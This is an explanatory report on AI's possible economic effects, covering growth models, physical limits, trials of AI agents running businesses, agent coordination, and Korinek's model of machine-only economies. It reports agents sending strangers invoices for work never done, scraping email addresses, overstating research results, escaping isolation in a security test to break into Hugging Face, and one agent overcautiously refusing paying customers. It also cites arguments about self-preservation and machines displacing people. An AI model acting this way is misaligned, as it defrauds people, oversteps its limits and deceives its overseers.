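Much of this work builds on a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, AI that automates research can raise the growth rate or even produce a singularity, but tasks that are hard to automate can keep growth modest even when machines do nearly everything else.

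*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several research fields linked by two feedback loops. Progress in one field raises productivity in others, and higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

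Anton Korinek co-wrote both that paper and the Anthropic one, in which automated research hardly matters. In the Anthropic paper's most extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so its budget is also 32% higher, but the stock of ideas grows only 2.02% a year instead of 1.67%. By 2030 the stock is just 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

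The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what research can improve. In the Anthropic model, new ideas make people more productive at their existing tasks but don't automate any more tasks, and the user sets progress in AI itself as an input. Korinek and colleagues say that, for this reason, their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. Davidson and colleagues let research improve the systems that do the research. Choosing between the two results requires a judgment about how strongly better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.

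Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds that each of three routes could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are based on judgment. The software route has the lowest odds, but it could start soonest because it needs no new factories.

Forecasters usually judge the software loop by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a problem with using that comparison to predict how much large numbers of AI researchers would achieve. A thousand copies working in parallel may achieve much less than one researcher working a thousand times as fast, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

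### What would still be slow

Suppose a hospital spends half its money on diagnosis and paperwork and half on nursing. If AI makes diagnosis and paperwork free, a stay costs half as much. Making the AI a thousand times better after that saves nothing more. The hospital now spends all its money on nursing, and its costs fall only as fast as nurses become more productive.

Economists call this a *Baumol effect*, and it is the main reason many of them doubt that AI will produce explosive growth. Whatever is essential and hard to improve limits overall growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest that the limits might be jobs too messy to automate completely, services that people value for the human relationship, and scarce physical inputs. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek describes a fast-growing machine economy alongside a human economy whose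 bottleneck is "human touch". As machine-made goods get cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their money on them, and the goods then count for less in real GDP, even if machines produce far more of them.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept the logic but complain that people who invoke it rarely say how much growth it would prevent. They give an unfavourable case in which a quarter of tasks cannot be automated and the elasticity between tasks is only a third. By their formula, output would still rise eightfold. Spread over 20 years, that is 11% a year, too slow to count as explosive but far faster than any rich country grows now.

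They treat the difficulty of *alignment*, making an AI system's goals fit human interests, as the same kind of bottleneck. If companies can't trust AI to act unsupervised, people have to keep making decisions, and those decisions become the slow part. They concede that the figure of a quarter of all tasks is less far-fetched in that case, but still think it unlikely that this would prevent explosive growth.

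Slow automation could also lower annual growth by spreading the gains over more years. A ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years would average only about 12% a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation could plausibly take at most 30 to 40 years from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy. They think general-purpose robots are the most likely cause of a long delay.

Demand could also limit growth if people don't want a hundred times as much stuff, but buyers need not be human. An economy can grow by supplying chips and electricity to more AI systems, much as a country can double its output by doubling its population without making anyone richer. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that explosive growth is harder to achieve if only human consumption counts. They still see plenty of room for growth in that case, because raising everyone to the living standards of their country's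 richest residents would multiply output many times without any new products.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for getting round it would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery, but smugglers got both out. This is only one precedent, and data centres are harder to hide than spinning machines. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the size of AI's computing facilities makes AI easier to regulate, at least until better software reduces the need for them.

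Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls their paper and a similar earlier report useful thought experiments with limited methods. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, one participant warns that the further economists take a model from what it was built to explain, the less they can trust its simplifications. Besiroglu answers by pointing to the speed-ups that came with farming and industry, which Hanson also relied on. These are better evidence that growth could speed up again than of how fast it would become.

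There is little evidence on how severe bottlenecks are. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates are above 1. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti prefer a value below 0.5. To study past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

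### Energy, land and heat

Physical limits will certainly stop growth at some point, and Erdil and Besiroglu ask how soon. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use, and only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land is built up. If each unit of output kept needing as much energy and land as it does now, land would run out first, after the economy had grown about 67-fold. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 16 years.

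So these limits would allow explosive growth but end it within a generation, unless machines came to use resources more efficiently. The calculation also counts farmland and forest as room for expansion, so growth up to these limits could take land that people need for food.

Waste heat would limit how much energy an economy could use even if the supply were unlimited, because nearly all the energy used ends up as heat. People use about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundred times as much would be about 4 watts per square metre, similar to the initial warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy use would take more than 230 years to reach that level if it grew by 2% a year, but less than 18 years if it grew by 30%. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion all add this heat in full. Solar panels add much less, because most of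 the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

Greater efficiency could postpone all of these dates, but the record is not very encouraging. Naudé's figures show energy use rising almost as fast as GDP per person. AI might improve on that record, and Growiec and Prettner mention fusion and quantum computing as possible breakthroughs, though they call these highly speculative.

A more immediate limit is how fast factories can build factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on the forum LessWrong, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. It assumes that robots and computers do all the work, using present-day production methods. Today's economy is poorly suited to rapid expansion because it produces too many services and consumer goods and does too little mining and heavy manufacturing. The second essay keeps human consumption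 fixed and reinvests everything else. Even then, energy production can't double within two years, but it could within about four, or 19% growth a year.

After that, the limit is each industry's *payback time*, which the fourth essay defines as the time its capital needs to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it uses from other industries. If a steelworks takes two years to produce enough to replace itself, each one can add at most half a new steelworks per year, however well it is managed. Better technology could shorten these times, but growth at this pace can begin only once machines can do all physical work, including building and repairing robots.

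No large economy has come close to growing by 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. They argue that doubling that best rate is plausible if AI helps build the factories. But China was catching up, and could buy or copy machines that other countries had already invented.

### What the forecasts assume

Korinek and colleagues offer three scenarios for the United States but don't say how likely each is. The first five rows of the table are assumptions and the last two are results.

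| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
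| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

People who disagree only moderately about each assumption can predict very different economies, because the model multiplies the assumptions together. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect two and a half times as many tasks as in the modest one, people use it three times as often, and the gain (measured in logarithms, as in the model) is 2.7 times as large. The combined boost to productivity is therefore 20 times as large.

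The 15% figure is for a single year in which AI use is spreading rapidly. The model covers only cognitive work, which employs 62% of US workers, and includes no advances in robotics. Without them, growth would have to slow once AI had taken over most office work. The paper stops at 2030 largely for this reason.

The extreme scenario also needs enough investment to make the capital stock 56% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows by more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because investors around the world can finance computing equipment and companies can install it in a year or two. If chips or power stations took longer to build, growth would be slower.

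Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they show that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, but they don't expect the real economy to meet all the conditions for it. Automation would have to be fast everywhere, and people would have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines made. Companies would need enough customers to justify the investment. The economy would have to withstand AI-driven cyberattacks, and automated research would have to produce explosive technological progress.

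A brief burst of growth doesn't seem to require everything on this list. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no help from automated research in the wider economy, though it assumes rapid progress in AI itself. The list is more convincing as a set of requirements for growth that stays above 10% year after year.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how rich a country will be in 15 years before guessing at a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as it was at the start. This is a useful check when people quote large percentages casually, but sounding outlandish isn't evidence against a number, since a hundredfold increase would have sounded outlandish to a farmer in 1700 too.

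Their baseline is close to the 5.4% in the substantial scenario, so the main disagreement is over how seriously to take the extreme one. Other forecasts also differ mainly in how much work they assume AI will do. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists two from 2023 in which AI adds 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The research organisation RAND simulates 2025 to 2045 and finds that growth averages 3.8 points higher if society adopts AI agents than if it restricts AI to tools, assuming developers solve the safety problems. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which the world economy grows by 12% a year once machines do 40% of tasks, even with several extra obstacles, and explosively when they can do nearly everything.

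Moll and Imas have bet money that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet tests the most extreme forecasts rather than their own baseline. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios start to diverge sooner, but almost all of the difference appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how quickly AI was improving, how fast it was spreading and how much it raised productivity where people used it.

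## How much economic activity do AI agents run by themselves today?

AI agents do a lot of work inside businesses that people run, but they have produced very little by themselves. The growth forecasts in the previous section depend on that changing. Several companies tested agents directly in 2026 by giving them money, a bank account and a business to see whether they would make a profit.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

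The most recent trial is *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) by Andon Labs, a company that builds and tests AI-run businesses. Three current leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses from scratch, and all 15 lost money.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a website and email. The agents could launch other agents to help them. The businesses opened on November 30. The rules banned cold outreach (contacting strangers to sell them something), required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and excluded anything customers could get by asking a chatbot.

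| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra ranked first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. An agent that spent nothing would have ranked above it, so a high rank reflects caution more than business skill.

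Fable's results are better evidence of whether agents can sell. Most of its revenue came from permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. The funeral business had the highest revenue of all 15 businesses, at $338, and also the largest loss, at $503, so it spent about $841 to make two sales. Every sale in the trial came through Google's advertising. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, Fable's five businesses would then have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013. This fits Andon Labs' conclusion, which Faisal reports, that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

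The losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. But 77 hours is a harsh deadline, and many human founders would also lose money in their first three days. The ban on cold outreach, though justified, removed a common way for small firms to find their first customers.

### Invoices for strangers

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes a trial in which seven leading models each got $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account, an email address and 72 hours. Their only instruction was to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites and found no customers. Their only income was $5 that one agent, Grok 4.5, paid itself.

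Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered to audit people's software code. When its email services began blocking its messages, it switched to sending invoices through the payments company Stripe, which emails them automatically. It sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered and it had not done. Grok collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent another $81 of unsolicited invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices. If any recipients had paid by mistake, money would have changed hands without anyone producing anything.

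Nearly all the agents were idle most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Even so, running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times the $360 that the agents spent on their businesses. A similar ratio in MMM-Bench would have turned modest losses into large ones.

Some of the obstacles had little to do with business skill. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which Bottleneck Labs put an OpenAI model in charge of an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. The agent couldn't post on sites such as Reddit or get its advertising accounts to work, and a fault in the bank's software made its virtual card unusable. It still spent $99.50 on a service that supplies testers for new apps, and it set up the order to encourage them to pay for the product. The app went from 61 users to 66 and made no new revenue. The lab puts the total loss at $447, presumably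 mostly from the cost of running the model.

Websites could remove the first kind of obstacle fairly quickly if they wanted agents as customers. Doing so would not stop an agent from paying people to become its users or billing strangers.

### Businesses that already have customers

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, avoided having to find a first customer by buying three small online businesses, which its agent system, Steve, now runs. In a press release from November 2026, Skyfall AI reports that monthly revenue at one business grew to 2.3 times its earlier level over a quarter. The second has stabilised after shrinking for five years, and the third had been on the system for only a week. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, adds that revenue at the second business is still 3% below its level at purchase.

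These are the best results from any of the trials, but all the figures come from Skyfall, which is selling the idea and does not name the businesses. The press release gives no dollar amounts or profits, so revenue that more than doubled could have gone from $1,000 a month to $2,300. A business can also raise revenue by spending more on advertising than it gets back.

Steve also has a human owner who sets the goals and makes the most important decisions. Software checks each action against the owner's rules before it goes ahead. For example, an owner could let the system issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones.

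Physical shops run by AI agents have had mixed results. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* describes a small shop in Anthropic's office run by an agent called Claudius, which gave too much away to please its customers. Andon Labs then added a second agent as its boss, with targets such as selling 100 items a week. The shop eventually became profitable, though perhaps only because customers had grown tired of haggling. A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The same article reports that Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by another agent, had no customers and was losing money fast in September. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a more positive account of an AI-run café in Stockholm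 after two weeks, but people may visit only once, for the novelty.

### Tasks where agents do better

The same models do well when the business is simulated. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol, which couldn't earn a dollar from a real app, finishes with an average of $9,619, and GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. A simulation has no bot detectors or broken bank software, and its customers behave as programmed.

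Agents do better still in mathematics, where a computer program can check each step of a proof. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a proof that fills about 15,000 pages. Agents learn immediately when a proof is bad, which they can't do with an advertisement, because a lack of response could have almost any cause.

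Software is the best-studied case, and it shows how much work can fail to become output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used GitHub activity and records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers to compare those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. It measured coding activity by *commits*, the batches of changes a developer saves. Tools that finish a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

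The developers made 180% more commits, but MIT Sloan reports that they worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, so commits per release more than doubled. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use. GDP measures what buyers get, so an app that nobody uses adds little to it.

They attribute this to the steps people still have to do, such as deciding what to build and whether it is ready to publish. They estimate a very low elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, 0.25. In the previous section's formula for machines and workers, that value would limit output to 1.26 times its starting level, however much the machines did. The formula gives both inputs equal weight, which may not be right for software. The limit also holds only while some steps need a person, and the study can't show how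 long that will be.

Inventing better AI would matter most for growth, because of the feedback loops in the previous section. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew about it.

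### Coordination among agents

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, offers another reason why highly skilled agents have changed the economy so little. It argues that tests of individual models measure the wrong thing, because firms do most of an economy's work. A firm's output depends on its members' *competence*, or skill at particular tasks, and their *coordination*, or how well they work together.

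Suppose a product needs both code and writing. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The paper combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the weaker skill, so each person scores 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 for each skill and scores 5. An AI system that scores 3 for each skill would score 3 overall, which is higher than any of these people alone but lower than the team.

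Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. In the paper's main example, a firm with m members and average coordination c produces:

Output per member = competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the output lost to coordinating members. If coordination, c, is below 1, this loss keeps growing as the firm does, and output per member peaks at 1.75/(1−c) − 1 members. The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their output per member is highest in a firm of six. Two firms of six produce 165 units in total, while a single firm of twelve produces 159. Higher competence raises both totals by the same proportion and doesn't change the best size.

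People get in one another's way because they have limited attention, lose information when they hand work to one another, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of a single AI model could in principle pass on everything they know about a task and all pursue the same goal. If this pushed c above 1, each new member would help its colleagues' work more than it hindered it, and a larger firm would always be more productive than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues call such AI *supercooperative*.

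### How AI-only firms could displace human ones

Machines need not be supercooperative to put people out of work. In one of the paper's examples, AI copies score 4 for both coding and writing, which is worse than a human team's 5. A copy costs 1 unit to run, and people won't work for less than 1 unit because they could get that much elsewhere. Once wages have fallen to that minimum, whichever kind of firm produces more per member is cheaper. A human team produces 13.8 units per member. The paper's formula gives these figures for AI-only firms:

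| Coordination among AI copies | Best firm size | Output per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 12.2 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 13.7 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 18.3 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 21.6 |

At a coordination of 0.80, human firms are cheaper and all twelve specialists have jobs. As coordination improves, the specialists can keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, until pay reaches the minimum. Just above 0.85, AI-only firms can charge less than it costs a human firm to produce anything. The human firms go out of business, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs without any manager replacing a worker with a machine.

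Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs expects more disruption from companies with no human staff undercutting existing companies than from AI tools inside existing companies, according to Fortune (2026).

When people and machines work in the same firm, the change can be gradual. In another of the paper's examples, a mixed firm goes from between four and five human specialists to none as the AI copies' skill rises from 3 to about 3.3 and coordination among them stays at 0.96.

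Below the threshold of 1, a growing industry adds more small firms. Above it, costs rise more slowly than output, so in a very large market nearly all production ends up in firms about as big as the market itself. For instance, making ten times as much might cost only about six times as much. Small markets don't have room for firms that large. In the paper's main example, where people will work for as little as 0.25 units, human specialists in a small market still have jobs after AI has become better than them at everything. The paper doesn't examine what happens to them if AI keeps improving, and it presents these results as scenarios, not forecasts.

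There is decent evidence that agents coordinate badly today. Imas and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which systems of several agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, and another in which adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Those studies tested older models. More recently, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together, because agents that train together tend to end up working separately. In a small example from Skyfall, two agents kept handing the same website update back to each other.

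Other evidence suggests that agents can coordinate well in some settings. The mathematical agents at Axiom Math did so under human direction. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security test set up a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents were not doing their assigned task, but it still suggests that agents can act together.

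The failures in the business trials so far look more like one agent's poor judgement than poor coordination between agents, though better teamwork might have helped. Fable's businesses failed because too few visitors bought anything, and Qwen's because nobody had asked for its audits. Coordination may become the main obstacle later, once a single agent can reliably run a small shop. Imas recommends tracking it more closely now, since most tests of AI don't measure it. Imas also expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets.

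### What agents do, and who keeps the money

Agents already do a good deal of work, especially in software, and some inventing, especially in mathematics. In the trials, they also made decisions that an owner or manager normally makes, such as what to sell and how much to charge. But people supplied the money, set the goal, and could stop the agent at any time, as Bottleneck Labs did. Agents don't yet consume anything in the economic sense.

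Agents don't own anything either. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an influential view among legal scholars that the law's task is to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems create benefits or cause harm. Companies can own property, but the US state of Delaware requires their directors to be natural persons, which rules out AI systems. An agent can operate a bank account, but the money in it belongs to the person or company that holds the account.

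The trials followed this pattern. Andon Labs signed the lease for the Stockholm café, according to PYMNTS. When the agent that runs Andon Market hired two full-time staff, Andon Labs became their legal employer, as Fortune reports, and guaranteed their pay. Andon Labs would keep any profit the shop earned, and for now it has to cover the losses. Even the AI-run corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose would have human owners.

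## Could an economy run without human workers, customers or owners?

An economy could in principle run without people if machines could make everything that machines need, including electricity, chips, buildings and spare parts. The AI agents in the previous section were nowhere near able to do this, but economists have worked out what a machine-only economy would look like and what would determine whether people survived alongside one.

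### Who would buy the output?

Many people think an economy without human workers would collapse, because workers are also customers. On this view, if machines did all the work, people would have no wages to spend on what the machines make, and companies would go bankrupt. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, describes a similar chain of events in the form of a memo from June 2028. The firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In it, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. US unemployment reaches 10.2%, share prices fall 38%, and commentators start talking about "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

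The trouble with this story is that total income equals total output, so if wages fall while output holds up, other incomes must rise. What happens next depends on how the recipients use the money. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities. Profits get reinvested, distributed, taxed or spent, and lower costs also reduce prices, so each remaining dollar buys more.

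One of Citrini Research's examples shows where the money saved on wages might go. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Half of the $30 million cut from pay goes to AI suppliers, and the other half goes to profits or lower prices. Chipmakers do very well throughout the slump. Spending has moved from workers' households to data centres, which is terrible for the workers but doesn't stop production.

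*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) states the worry more carefully. In its model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but shares the lost sales with its rivals. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI. With the paper's illustrative figures, the worker makes up 30% of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products. So replacing the worker saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. If there are ten firms, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales. Firms therefore automate too much, and in an industry with very many firms they automate about twice as much as would maximize their combined profits.

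This is a good reason to expect excessive automation, and perhaps a painful slump, but it doesn't show that production must stop. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and the problem shrinks when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let some of that money return to it. The model also covers only one industry. If its owners spend their profits on computer chips, the sales lost to that industry go to a chip factory.

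The buyers do not have to be people either. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". Some demand already comes from outside human consumption. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divides US spending in 2018 into $13.9 trillion that people consumed, $3.6 trillion of investment, which he counts as going to machines, and $3.5 trillion of government spending that served both people and machines. He adds that the figure for machines is too low because the national accounts treat most of what machines use as an intermediate cost.

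Companies today generally invest in machines only because they hope to sell something to people eventually, but this reflects who owns the companies. A mine can supply a steelworks that makes diggers for the mine, and this loop can keep growing without selling anything to people, for as long as whoever controls it puts the output back in. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) compare this with algal blooms. Algae take in sunlight and material from the sea, and sometimes poison swimmers, without any human involvement.

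### Korinek's model

Korinek's 2018 model uses the approach from the first section, which treats humans and machines alike. *Subsistence* is the output an entity needs to maintain and replace itself. If either group gets more than its subsistence, its numbers rise in the next period, and if it gets less, they fall. One input, T, cannot multiply. It could be land or energy, and the example below calls it land.

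In the simplest version, there is a single good, which feeds people and powers machines:

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

Y is output, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work each human and each machine does. Landowners receive a share α of output as rent. Because the formula adds human and machine work together, a machine can replace a person at everything.

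If T, A_h and both subsistence levels are 1, and α is 0.5, output is the square root of the total work. With no machines, the human population settles at 1, which could stand for a billion people. At that size, output is just enough to feed everyone, and each person gets 0.5 in wages and 0.5 in rent.

The next case adds machines that each do the work of four people, and people own everything, including the machines. Owners add machines until the last one produces only the 1 unit it needs for upkeep. An extra machine produces 2 divided by the square root of the total work, so they stop when total work reaches 4 and output reaches 2. Each human and each machine uses 1 unit of output, so there must be 2 of them in total, and together they must do 4 units of work. That gives 4/3 humans and 2/3 of a machine. The human wage has halved to 0.25, but rent now brings in 0.75 per person. People are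 better off as a group even though their labour is worth less.

If machines own the land instead, the rent pays for more machines. They multiply until there are 4, which do 16 units of work and produce 4 units of output, all of which goes to their upkeep. A person could earn only an eighth of subsistence, so no humans survive. GDP is twice as high as when people owned everything. The last machine adds only half the output it needs for upkeep, the same kind of overbuilding as in the bottom row of the Ely and Szentes example in the first section.

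The same formulas show what happens with better machines:

| Work one machine does, in humans | Humans, if people own everything | Human wage in that case | Machines, if machines own the land | What a human could earn in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 |

In the top row, people gain nothing from machines, because the first one would add exactly what it costs to run. As machines improve beyond that level, the economy supports more people if people own everything, even as wages approach zero.

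The number of "humans" counts subsistence bundles, each just enough to keep one person alive, so 1.33 means that the economy gives people a third more than it took to keep the original population alive. The model assumes that people multiply until each has only enough to live on, so the extra goes to supporting more people. If the population stayed at 1, each person would have 1.25 bundles with machines that do the work of four people, and about 25 bundles with machines that do the work of a hundred.

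Ownership can also fall between the two extremes. If each machine does the work of four people, and people own five-ninths of the land while machines own the rest, there are 2 machines and 1 human. That is the same number of people as before machines existed.

Whether the machines are legally free matters much less. When people own all the land, machines that work for themselves are what Korinek calls "emancipated but broke", because they earn just enough to cover their upkeep, the same as machines that belong to someone.

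### What could keep people alive

Korinek then considers a more general economy with many goods, in which machines keep getting more productive, without assuming a particular production formula. He concludes that human wages and the human population both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds.

1. **People keep all the property.** They can then live on rent, as in the example, even if their wages collapse.
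2. **Machines have no use for the fixed inputs that people's goods require.** Machines that used only deserts, for instance, would leave farmland alone. This is hard to rely on, because a wheat field is also a good place for solar panels.
3. **Human labour is essential to something that machines need.** If only people could repair the equipment that makes chips, machines could not do without them.

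Human labour is currently the clearest protection, because people build the data centres and keep them running. Transformative AI would by definition remove that protection, since it could do all of this work itself. The next section covers whether people could still earn something by doing what they are relatively least bad at, which economists call *comparative advantage*.

The property condition seems stricter than necessary. Suppose each machine does the work of a hundred people, and machines own nine-tenths of the land in the example. The other tenth still supports about 4.8 humans, almost five times the original population, because land has become so valuable. Even if people could no longer trade with machines, they could farm their tenth by hand and support a tenth of the original population. So human numbers approach zero only if people lose nearly all their land.

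Machines might gradually buy people's land because they are more productive or more patient than people, who spend part of their income on themselves. In his slides for economists later in 2018, Korinek also mentions machines that extract wealth from people through superior intelligence or take it by force.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption about population is the easiest to doubt. Korinek's 2019 slides list several alternatives, including a constant population and one that grows at a fixed rate. They describe the Malthusian version, in which subsistence limits the population, as relevant to less developed countries. Elsewhere, people spend much of their income on education and health care instead of having as many children as they can feed. Dropping the Malthusian assumption makes the good outcome much better, because people become richer instead of more numerous,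 but it doesn't help in the bad outcome, where people earn an eighth of what they need to stay alive and will die whatever the birth rate.

With only one good, people and machines compete as directly as possible, since every unit a machine uses is one that someone could have eaten. In reality, people need food and machines need electricity, as the Darden School of Business account notes, so they compete only for whatever is used to produce both. But someone with access to almost unlimited computing power could still struggle to pay for food. Korinek points out that what machines need is getting cheaper faster than what people need, because people's goods take more human labour to produce.

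The model's result also depends on land being a fixed input. Without land in the formula (α = 0), one person's work adds the same amount however many machines there are, and the human wage stays at 1. Korinek identifies the scarcity of such inputs as the mechanism that endangers people. A machine economy with plenty of spare land and energy might therefore cause little harm until it reached the limits described in the third section.

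The model takes secure property for granted. It has no courts or police, yet a landowner whose labour is worthless depends entirely on others respecting the title. The model also treats people as a single group. In the case where people own everything, which is meant to be the best outcome for humanity, the wage is only a quarter of subsistence, so anyone who owned no land would starve. A later section considers whether property, taxes or political power could protect such people.

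Finally, machines in the model have interests of their own, in the sense that they use whatever they receive to maintain and multiply themselves. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on building markets for AI agents, describes machines as having no drive to survive or prosper and therefore needing goals from outside. That may be right, but a goal from outside can have the same effect, since software that a company instructs to grow as fast as possible will buy more machines whether or not it wants anything. Korinek's 2019 slides also cite an argument that almost any final goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system reasons to preserve itself and accumulate resources.

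### The production web

Korinek compares possible outcomes but does not model how an economy would get from one to another. Critch and Russell suggest a route in a story about what they call the *production web*.

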